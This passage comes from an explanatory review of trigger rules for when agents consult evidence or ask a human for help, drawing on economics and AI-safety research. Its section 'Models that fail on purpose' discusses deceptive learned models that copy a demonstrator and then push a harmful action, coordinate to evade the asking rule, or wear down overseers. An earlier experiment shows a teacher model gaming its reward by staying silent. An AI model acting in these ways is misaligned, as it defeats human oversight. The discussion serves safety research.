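Halving the variance carries an attention penalty of 0.35λ wherever the agent starts, but the benefit depends on the starting variance. Suppose λ = φ = 1 and the available evidence is perfectly accurate. The agent gains 1 by reducing the variance from 2 to 1, which is well above the penalty of 0.35, but only 0.2 by reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2, which is below the penalty. The best policy is to attend to the evidence until the remaining variance is λ/(2φ), here 0.5, and to ignore the evidence if the variance is already at or below that level. An agent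 that starts with a variance of 2 therefore moves 75% of the way towards what the evidence indicates, one that starts at 1 moves 50% of the way, and one that starts at 0.5 doesn't move.

This amounts to a trigger rule based on low confidence. The agent checks when its uncertainty passes a threshold, which falls as the stakes rise and rises as attention takes more effort. But the agent can only apply the rule to the variance it thinks it has. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues add overprecision, a form of overconfidence in which people believe their estimates are more accurate than they are. The table shows how far the agent moves towards the evidence, using their illustrative numbers of φ = 2, a true variance of 4 and evidence whose noise also has a variance of 4.

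| Agent's belief about its own variance | Attention is free | Price of 1 | Price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Half the true figure | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| A third of the true figure | 25% | 6% | 0% |

Overconfidence reduces attention even when attention is free, and it makes the agent cut back more when attention isn't free. Raising the stakes has the same effect as making attention closer to free, so with very high stakes every row approaches its figure in the "free" column. Even then, the most overconfident agent would move only 25% of the way when it should move 50%. Wang and colleagues' gate had a similar problem. When they gave it uncorrected confidence figures, it ran no checks, even though it had the right losses.

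### An experiment on overconfidence

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues tested these predictions online with 1,200 people, a sample representative of German adults. Each participant estimated the average age of the people in each of five group photographs and said how many years off the estimate was likely to be. The researchers measured overprecision as the gap between the actual and expected error. For a photograph of physicists at a conference in 1927, participants expected to be off by 5.2 years on average and were off by 11.

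The researchers then told two-thirds of the participants whether most of their answers had been closer to the truth or further from it than they expected, and told the rest nothing. All participants then gave estimates for five new photographs. This time, after each estimate, they saw a display with the true ages of fifteen people in the picture and could revise their answer. For half of the participants, the display also contained 85 irrelevant words, such as "table" and "spaghetti", which made the ages harder to pick out but left the information the same.

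Participants who had no feedback and a clean display moved about 60% of the way from their first estimate to the average of the ages on display. Those who had learned they were overconfident moved about 6.5 percentage points further, and the irrelevant words reduced the movement by about 14 points. Both results fit the model. The model also predicts that overconfidence makes people more sensitive to the difficulty of the display, but the preregistered analysis estimated this interaction at about one percentage point, indistinguishable from zero.

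People who learned that they were overconfident also rated the task as harder, and Bosch-Rosa and colleagues suspect that this offset part of the feedback's effect. In a further analysis, not registered in advance, they used each person's measured overconfidence instead of the feedback and found the interaction. With the cluttered display, each extra year of overconfidence went with a further drop in updating of 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. This evidence is weaker because they looked for the interaction after the planned test had failed and measured overconfidence after the feedback had changed it.

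The experiment also gave every participant the information, so none of them had to decide whether to look for it. It shows that overconfident people make less use of evidence they are given, and they would plausibly also be slower to look for evidence.

### When people start paying attention to inflation

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attention can jump at a threshold. Pfäuti (2024), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, measures attention to inflation by how much people change their forecasts after getting one wrong. Using a long-running survey of American households, he estimates that when inflation comes in one percentage point higher than people expected, they raise their next forecast by about 0.18 points if inflation is below roughly 4% and by about 0.35 points if it is above. A single step fits the data better than a gradual increase,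 and Pfäuti finds no sign that attention rises with inflation on either side of the threshold.

A larger number does not necessarily mean that people look things up more often. In Pfäuti's model, attention can rise because people are less certain, because information is easier to get, or because they think high inflation will last, and he reports evidence for all three. But he also cites a study by Korenok and colleagues that used Google searches, which are much closer to consulting a source, and found an American threshold of 3.55%.

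Under this rule, people are slower to learn that an inflation surge has ended than that it has begun. Suppose they expect 6%, but inflation has fallen back to 3% and stays there. With attention at 0.35, they would close half of the gap in under two updates. But 3% is below the threshold, so attention is back at 0.18 and closing half of the gap takes three and a half updates. Pfäuti argues that this slow adjustment helped keep American inflation above target into 2024. An AI agent whose trigger switches off as soon as conditions look normal could likewise keep a belief it formed during the disturbance.

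### Ignoring what rarely matters

So far the agent has had one quantity to keep track of. Real decisions depend on many, and Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, describes an agent that leaves most of them out. For each variable it multiplies two numbers: the typical size of the variable's departures from normal, and how much a unit of departure would change the best action. If the product is below a cut-off, the agent assumes that the variable has its default value, usually the average. If the product is above the cut-off, the agent takes account of a fraction of the departure:

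attention = 1 − (cut-off / usual effect on the action)²

Imagine an agent that orders stock for a shop and has a cut-off of 2 crates.

| Variable | Usual effect on the best order | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visitors | 5 crates | 84% |
| Temperature | 2.5 crates | 36% |
| Price of packaging | 1 crate | 0% |

On a day 10 degrees warmer than average, the agent orders as if it were 3.6 degrees warmer, and it ignores the price of packaging. Gabaix cites estimates that people respond to some taxes about 35% as strongly as they would with full attention, and that car buyers respond to fuel prices 72% as strongly, though another study of car buyers could not rule out full attention. He acknowledges that no experiment has established the exact formula.

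The agent decides which factors to attend to based on how much each one usually changes, before it sees the actual change. If the price of packaging moves by ten times its normal amount, the best order changes by 10 crates, twice the usual effect of visitor numbers, but the agent orders as if the price had not moved. A surprise trigger would catch this only if the agent was already reading the price.

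The partial attention in the table comes from assuming that the cost of attention rises with the amount paid. A database query is closer to a fixed charge for a complete answer. With a fixed charge, the agent in the example would look up any variable with a usual effect above about 2.8 crates, so it would check visitor numbers fully and skip the other two variables. Gabaix avoids fixed charges because they make the general problem intractable. With n variables there are 2ⁿ sets of look-ups to compare, which is 1,024 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty. The same problem arises with Wang and colleagues' gate, which is therefore limited to single checks and pairs.

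### Surprise that changes the model

Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) describes an agent that reconsiders its model of the world when something surprises it. The agent holds one model, which gives a probability to every possible event, and has a rough idea of how plausible the alternatives are. If the model gave an event a probability above a small threshold ε, the agent updates the model by Bayes' rule. If the probability was ε or less, the agent multiplies the plausibility of each model by the probability that model gave the event, adopts the model with the highest product, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

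In the earlier example of the mismatched billing postcode, the agent's working model is that its records are current, which gives a mismatch a probability of 0.02. If the records are instead out of date, the probability is 0.60. Let ε be 0.05, equivalent to a surprise threshold of 4.3 bits.

| Initial plausibility (current / out of date) | Score for "current" | Score for "out of date" | Model after the mismatch |
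|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.060 | Out of date |
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.012 | Current |

The mismatch makes the agent reconsider in both rows, but the agent changes its mind only in the upper row. There, Ortoleva's agent acts as though it were certain that the records are out of date, whereas a Bayesian who kept considering both models would put the probability at 77%.

This rule makes the agent change its model without consulting a source. The agent learns nothing beyond the one mismatched postcode it has seen. It interprets the mismatch differently and may still be wrong. A designer could use the same trigger to make an agent phone the customer, but the benefit would then come from the phone call, which Ortoleva's results do not cover.

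Like any surprise trigger, the rule also reacts to improbable but irrelevant events, such as the appearance of a particular random order number. This may do little harm in Ortoleva's theory, because the agent usually returns to its previous model. But if every reconsideration required a paid query, the agent would regularly pay for needless checks.

Looking again only after surprising evidence can itself introduce a bias. *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2019) studies an agent that can draw as many signals as it likes without penalty but remembers only the last one. In the paper's example, an investment pays 1 in a good state and loses 2 in a bad state. The states are equally likely, and a signal is right 90% of the time. After a good signal, investing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. Forgetting that signal and following a new one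 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.79.

So the agent does better if it sometimes looks again after a good signal. In this example, the best policy is to look again after about 35% of good signals and never after a bad one. If the agent starts out leaning one way, then by the same logic it should accept evidence that agrees with its view and look again at evidence that does not. Jehiel and Steiner show that this produces confirmation bias, and that the agent can do no better with such a poor memory. An agent that keeps its earlier results and combines them does not need this bias. But an agent that re-checks only results that disagree with its view, and keeps only the latest answer, will drift towards whatever it believed at the start.

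### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward, a number between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each recommending an option and promising a reward.

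Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it repeatedly tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation. Each test adds the actual reward minus the predicted reward to the hypothesis's record, and this record must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

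They prove that such an agent is possible by building one around an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose hypothesis A promises 0.5 and delivers 0.5, while B promises 0.9, delivers 0.2 and starts with a wealth of 1.8. B wins the first two rounds, and its wealth falls to 1.1 and then 0.4. It can then bid only 0.4, so A wins the third round with a bid of 0.5.

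The agent never stops testing B, because every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. The allowance shrinks towards zero but adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so the tests continue but become less and less frequent. If B gets 1/n in round n, it can soon outbid A again. Each time B wins, it loses about 0.3, and its allowance must build up again before the next win. After a test in round 100, the next two come at about rounds 135 and 182.

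These conditions are enough to handle Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of π. In each round, the agent can take a fixed sum or a bet that pays the value of a binary digit too remote to compute. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts a reward slightly below ½. The bet will pay at least that much on average, so the agent cannot reject the hypothesis forever. If no feasible computation predicts the digits, the agent learns to value the bet at ½ without computing any of them. More generally, if one option always guarantees some reward and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

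The trigger here is a kind of disagreement, but it works in only one direction. The agent has to test a hypothesis only if the hypothesis promises more reward than the agent already expects. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.95 from shipping a parcel, and a hypothesis that the address is wrong promises 0.90 for holding it. The agent doesn't have to test that hypothesis, and will do so only after enough parcels have gone astray to bring its estimate for shipping below 0.90.

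The agent also tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends and taking the consequences, not by asking anyone whether it is right. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave sensibly only in the limit, and the theory sets no bound on how many rounds that takes. The guarantees concern average reward over an endless series, so they hold even if a finite number of tests end in disaster.

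## Asking for help when internal models disagree

An agent that has to avoid rare disasters needs a stronger guarantee than a good long-run average reward. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove one for an agent that asks for help when its internal models disagree. The agent takes over a job from a person, called the demonstrator, and tries to act as that person would. At any time, it can ask the demonstrator to choose the next action. The environment never resets, so the agent has to learn while doing the job and cannot start over after a mistake.

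The rule works as follows:

1. The agent holds a set of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every available action. It weights the models by Bayes' rule, according to how well they predicted the demonstrator's own choices.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the serious ones. A model is serious if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models.
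3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any serious model gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

This example has four models, two actions and an α of 0.05.

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of itself and heavier models | Probability of action A | Probability of action B | Serious? |
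|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1% | 0 | 1 | No |

Among the serious models, the lowest probability is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The agent therefore takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If α were 0.005, model 4, which has 1% of the weight, would count too. The lowest probability for A would then fall to 0, and the agent would ask with probability 0.9.

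Suppose model 2 is correct, so the demonstrator would choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. The agent chooses A on its own 60% of the time and B 10%, and the demonstrator makes the remaining 30% of choices. As long as the correct model is among those the agent takes seriously, the agent can never take an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

This rule has no threshold for disagreement. The parameter α determines which models count, and the probability of asking then rises smoothly as they disagree more. If two models give action A probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, the agent asks 1% of the time. Low confidence alone doesn't make the agent ask. If every model gives A and B 0.5 each, the lowest probabilities for each action add up to 1, so the agent doesn't ask and picks at random, as the demonstrator would.

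Unlike Wang and colleagues' gate, the rule doesn't depend on the stakes, so some of its checks will be unnecessary. Its advantage is that nobody has to specify which outcomes are bad.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why averaging the models, a more obvious design, can fail when a second system is trained to earn reward but penalized for departing from the imitator. Suppose one model with 1% of the weight is certain that the demonstrator would do something drastic. The average then gives that action a probability of at least 1%, so the reward-seeking system can take it for a penalty of at most about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). If the design instead uses the lowest probability that any serious model gives the action, a single serious model that rules it out makes the penalty infinite.

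In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies were positive in tone. A penalty limit of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation kept the teacher's behavior close to that of an ordinary language model. The teacher learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student scored as neutral. The experiment shows the weakness of ordinary imitation but does not test the asking rule.

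### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this model stays among the serious ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%.

They also prove that queries become rare. The cubes of the query probabilities at each step, added up over an endless run, have a finite expected total. The agent may never stop asking, but the probability has to fall towards zero. If it fell as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in T steps can grow no faster than T^(2/3).

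Another theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of an event when the agent is in charge, if that event would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. The limit falls to zero as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, but it falls slowly. For events that are already extremely rare, reducing the probability under the demonstrator from 1/n to 1/n² lowers the limit only about eightfold. The limit also rises with the length of the run. The theorem requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and it covers only runs in which the agent keeps treating the right model as a serious candidate.

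Cohen and colleagues think rare events deserve this attention because a person may have an arbitrarily good reason for never letting something happen. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that there was a limit to how bad a mistake could be and that the environment restarts.

### A test with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than their own, so they quit after a single restaurant that lacks a feature they always want.

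Over 20 runs with α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients need a restaurant on about 12,300 of those steps, and on the rest all the models agree on doing nothing. The agent therefore asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

The agent was extremely cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, its leading model put the probability of one combination of features for the second client at 22%. The agent used 11% because that was the figure from another model it still took seriously, even though that model had about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

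The theorem on queries can't explain this result. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The limit is so high partly because it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w when α shrinks along with w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. The test conditions were also favorable, since the right model was in the set and the agent could compute all the weights exactly.

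### Rules that watch a predicted error

Earlier imitators mostly used thresholds to decide when to ask for help. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, a 2017 method by Zhang and Cho predicts the imitator's error and asks for help when the prediction exceeds a set level. A 2019 method by Menda and colleagues defers to the demonstrator when several imitators disagree enough, or when the imitator's action is too far from the demonstrator's.

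Hoque and colleagues (2021) noticed that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than the same number spread over a day. Their imitator starts asking for help when the predicted error rises above one level, and keeps asking until it falls below a second, lower level. Suppose the levels are 0.30 and 0.10, and the predicted error changes as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
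|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Single level of 0.30 | Act | Ask | Act | Ask | Act | Act |
| Start at 0.30, stop at 0.10 | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Act |

With a single level, the agent interrupts the demonstrator twice and asks one question each time, while with a pair of levels it interrupts once and asks four questions. Which is better depends on whether the main burden is being interrupted or answering questions.

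In experiments, these methods reduced queries and kept losses low, but only in environments that restart. They also depend on the error prediction, because an imitator that is wrong doesn't ask for help if its predicted error is low.

### When every serious model makes the same mistake

Asking only when models disagree has the same problem if none of the serious models is right. Suppose they all give 0.99 to shipping a parcel to the stored address and 0.01 to holding it, but the demonstrator has heard that the customer moved and would hold it. The lowest probabilities that any model gives to each action add up to 1, which leaves no probability for asking. The agent therefore never asks, and it ships the parcel 99% of the time.

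If we add a serious model that is certain the demonstrator would hold the parcel, the lowest probability for shipping falls to 0, and the agent asks 99% of the time. So having the right model in the set protects the agent, and agreement among the other models is no substitute, however strong it is.

A mistake shared by all the models can also last, because the agent changes its weights only when the demonstrator makes a choice. If the agent never asks in a given situation, it gets no evidence there that it is wrong. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the right model is in the set. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that a close approximation may be good enough, but have not proved it.

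Even if the right model is in the set, setting α too high can exclude it. The designer should set α well below w, but has to estimate w without knowing which model is right, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice for doing this.

There is also no practical way yet to run the rule on large models. The obvious approximation is to train several neural networks and compare their predictions. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant explanations of the data. Networks with the same training data and similar designs could easily miss the same explanation, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that their predictions are right.

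The demonstrator has to be reliable too, because the agent copies whatever the demonstrator does and is guaranteed only to be about as safe as that person. The rule also assumes that the demonstrator answers every time, so a real agent would need a safe way to wait when no answer comes.

### Models that fail on purpose

Cohen presented the work online in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a model produced by training might pursue a goal of its own. Such a model could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, then predict a harmful action at a critical moment to get the agent to take it. Under the asking rule, the right model would disagree at that moment, so the agent would ask for help.

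In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano described a case in which the agent has to ask many questions. There are N models, one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the right model disagrees. On each of the others, a different bad model is the only one to disagree, and the action the rest recommend is fine. The agent sees one model disagree every time and can't tell when it is the right one, so it has to ask on all N decisions. With 1,000 models that means about 1,000 questions, whereas about 10 would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the models. Christiano thought the right model of a person might start with a weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would mean far too many questions to ask.

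Cohen agreed that the number can grow this fast and said his own proven limit is worse. But he expected most wrong models to make ordinary mistakes early on, so the first answers would eliminate many of them at once. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight the deliberately deceptive models have compared with the right one. His best guess was that deceptive models start with less weight because they are more complicated, since they must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. If deceptive models were 100 bits shorter than the right one, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

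Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that lets an agent act despite limited disagreement among its models. It applies to two possible actions and models that make definite predictions, and it assumes that deceptive models have a total initial weight of at most ε. The agent adds up the initial weights of the surviving models that support each action. It acts if the totals differ by more than ε or if all surviving models support the same action, and asks otherwise. With ε at 0.05, it would act on a split of 0.60 to 0.30 and ask on a split of 0.40 to 0.38. A lead of more than ε is safe because the deceptive models don't have enough weight to produce it.

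If the right model's weight is at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.0001, ε/δ is 100. Christiano agreed that this formula settled the number of questions for a demonstrator who never acts at random, but he still thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the deceptive models coordinated. They could all copy the right model until it no longer counted as serious, and then recommend the harmful action together. Cohen answered that this can't happen if α is low enough. Models that make the same predictions as the right one can't gain weight relative to it, because Bayes' rule multiplies all their weights by the same number. When their predictions differ from its predictions, the right model still counts as serious, so the agent asks for help.

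The models could also spread out their departures to use up the demonstrator's time. Cohen doubted that they would, since a model that departs early is caught and gains nothing from wearing the demonstrator down for the others. Another participant objected that some deceptive models might share enough of their goals to make the sacrifice. Cohen thought this possible but expected few such models. He did say that waiting could help the models if the operators quietly raised α after a billion questions. People tired of being asked might well do this, and the theorem would no longer protect them.

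Coordination alone does not defeat the rule, but it could make the rule require too many questions to be practical. Neither Cohen nor his critics could say how many a realistic set of models would require. The rule could also require too much computation. In the comments on his *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski pointed out that consulting N models makes both training and use N times slower, and he expected N to be large. Cohen replied that practical versions of every method take shortcuts and that this one could too. He said he had reduced the problem to getting a diverse set of models out of a neural network, which remains to be done. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since argued more generally against the claim that advanced imitators pose an extinction risk, including the version based on deceptive models.

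### An agent that expects the worst

An imitator is designed only to match its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a reward-seeking agent that can outperform its mentor, the person it asks for help. The agent holds models of both the world and the mentor. It selects the most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

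Suppose an agent has two world models left and rewards run from 0 to 1. A bold plan earns 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other, and a cautious plan earns 0.5 in both. The agent prefers the cautious plan because its worst case, 0.5, is higher. To decide whether to ask a mentor for help, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random, weighted by probability, and works out what the mentor would earn. It asks for help if that figure exceeds 0.5 plus a random positive number. If the mentor would earn 0.8 and the random number is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent asks when the number is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time.

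This agent asks because the mentor might do better, whereas the imitator asks because its models disagree. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, with a high enough share, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The mentor may cause such an event first, and then the guarantee no longer covers it. As with the imitator, nobody has to list the events in advance, but the true world and the true mentor must both be among the models. The rule would also discourage harmless or useful novelties, and it is generally infeasible to compute exactly.

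### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Without help, an agent may have no safe way to learn. Suppose it has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how a mentor can help in such cases. In its model, the agent's action at each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these.

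Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent whose share of queries falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

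For instance, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least nine-tenths of the sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong half the time in those sections. In the proof's construction, with its one free constant set to 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

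The positive result requires the mentor's policy to be fixed and to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires local generalization, Plaut and colleagues' term for the assumption that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action, then checks the past situations in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If none is within a set distance of the current situation, the agent asks the mentor. As the run gets longer, the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks.

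*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where some actions can't be reversed. It proved that the total reward lost compared with the mentor and the number of queries both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Both growth rates depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. The table shows what these rates would mean over a million steps, leaving out constants and other factors.

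| Dimensions | Steps with a query, 2024 rate | Steps with a query, 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

At the later rate, an agent working in ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring its queries down to 1% of steps. These are upper limits, and an agent might ask less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded examples could help a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

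In both versions, the agent also asks at random, even in familiar situations. The 2025 algorithm's agent then still takes its own action, so the answer improves only later decisions, by correcting the learning algorithm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator makes no random queries when its models agree, so a mistake the models share can persist.

The distance threshold depends on how well the agent judges similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm would normally carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. It would think the situation was familiar and not ask for help. The proof assumes that the agent measures the relevant distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody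 knows how to build one. It also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't see that a customer has moved, however carefully that agent measures distance.

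## How language-model agents decide to search

The asking rules in the last section need either many models or a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. An agent built on a language model usually has neither, so its trigger signal has to come from its one large model. Designers can look at the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, ask it how sure it is, have it answer several times and compare the results, or inspect its internal activity.

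### Reading a signal from one model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it writes an address in five tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95. If the agent searches when its score is below 0.5, it would search if the score were the lowest probability, 0.30, but not if it were the geometric mean, 0.75. The model already computes these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But they measure how predictable the wording is, and a true statement can score low just because there were several good ways to phrase it.

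Asking the model is also easy, but Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that small changes in wording could noticeably change the reply. They used three versions of the question, including "Do you need help?" and "Do you know the answer?"

A designer can also have the model answer the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 answers to each of a set of math problems and computed the entropy of the answers. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree, and 0.72 bits if 80% agree and the rest share one alternative. This resembles measuring disagreement between models, but a single model may repeat the same error every time.

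The fourth signal comes from hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Researchers have the model answer a set of questions without tools, label the ones it gets wrong as needing a tool, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. The probe can then estimate whether a new question needs a tool before the model writes anything.

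Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes for six open models on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 others. The probes scored a random task that needed a tool higher than a random task that did not 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). If the scores for both kinds of task are normally distributed with equal spread, that is a sensitivity, d', of about 1.7 to 2.5. The tasks ranged from naming the capital of France to giving facts about invented people, so the two kinds may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in real requests.

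*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a weaker signal for individual agent steps. With the open model GPT-OSS, a probe flagged 74% of the steps that required a tool and 23% of those that didn't, which gives a d' of about 1.4.

More elaborate signals don't necessarily work better. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 general measures of uncertainty with eight methods designed to decide when to search. The general measures produced about equally good answers with less computation. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, answer quality hardly changed, but the signals became much worse at showing whether the model knew the answer.

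### From a fixed threshold to a trained decision

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) describes FLARE, an early trigger rule for language models that uses token probabilities. The model drafts its next sentence and keeps it if every token has a probability of at least a threshold θ. Otherwise, it searches for relevant documents and rewrites the sentence. The model never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1.

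FLARE also uses the draft as the search query, so a mistake in the draft could bring up misleading pages. To reduce this risk, it removes the doubtful words from the query or turns them into a question. If the model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania but is unsure of the university, FLARE can search for which university he attended. In tests on four tasks with a version of GPT-3.5, FLARE did about as well as, or better than, methods that searched once or on a schedule. But if the model is confident about the wrong university, no token's probability falls below θ, so FLARE doesn't search.

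By 2026, researchers were training models to decide when to search. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, first measured how a model's token probabilities related to the accuracy of its conclusions. They took 50,000 points at which a model had decided to search, withheld the search results, and had the model write 32 conclusions at each point. They then fitted a curve that converts the average uncertainty of the wording into the share of conclusions that were right, and called the curve's output reliability.

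During training, they used the curve to score each step the model took. The score for a step without a search is the reliability of its conclusion minus a fixed reference level. The score for a step with a search is the reliability with the search results minus the reliability without them. This example uses invented figures and a reference level of 0.50.

| What the model does | Reliability without the results | Reliability with the results | Score |
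|---|---|---|---|
| Continues without searching | 0.80 | – | +0.30 |
| Continues without searching | 0.20 | – | −0.30 |
| Searches | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Searches | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.02 |

The total reward is the reward for a right answer in the right format plus 0.2 times the average score over all steps. After training, the model decides when to search, without the curve or any explicit threshold.

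On seven sets of questions, a model trained this way answered 69.3% correctly and made 1.64 searches per question. HiPRAG, the best earlier method, answered 67.2% correctly and made 1.76. The reduction came from questions that need only one fact, where searches fell by 21%, while searches rose by 7% on questions that require combining several.

The curve accounts for most of the improvement. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy was 61.2% without the step scores, 61.9% with scores based on raw token probabilities, and 65.9% with scores based on the curve.

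Because the method rewards conclusions that look reliable, a model could learn to write more predictably without being right more often. Sun, Wu and Mao checked 10,000 search decisions by the trained model, using another language model to judge accuracy, and found that conclusions with higher reliability scores were still more accurate. The scores also don't account for stakes, so a wrong answer about a composer's birthplace counts as much as one about a drug dose.

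### A signal that the model does not use

A model can contain a good signal and still not act on it. For *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a model on a given question if the model was right all ten times, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions. The table shows how often each model used the tool, calculated from their counts.

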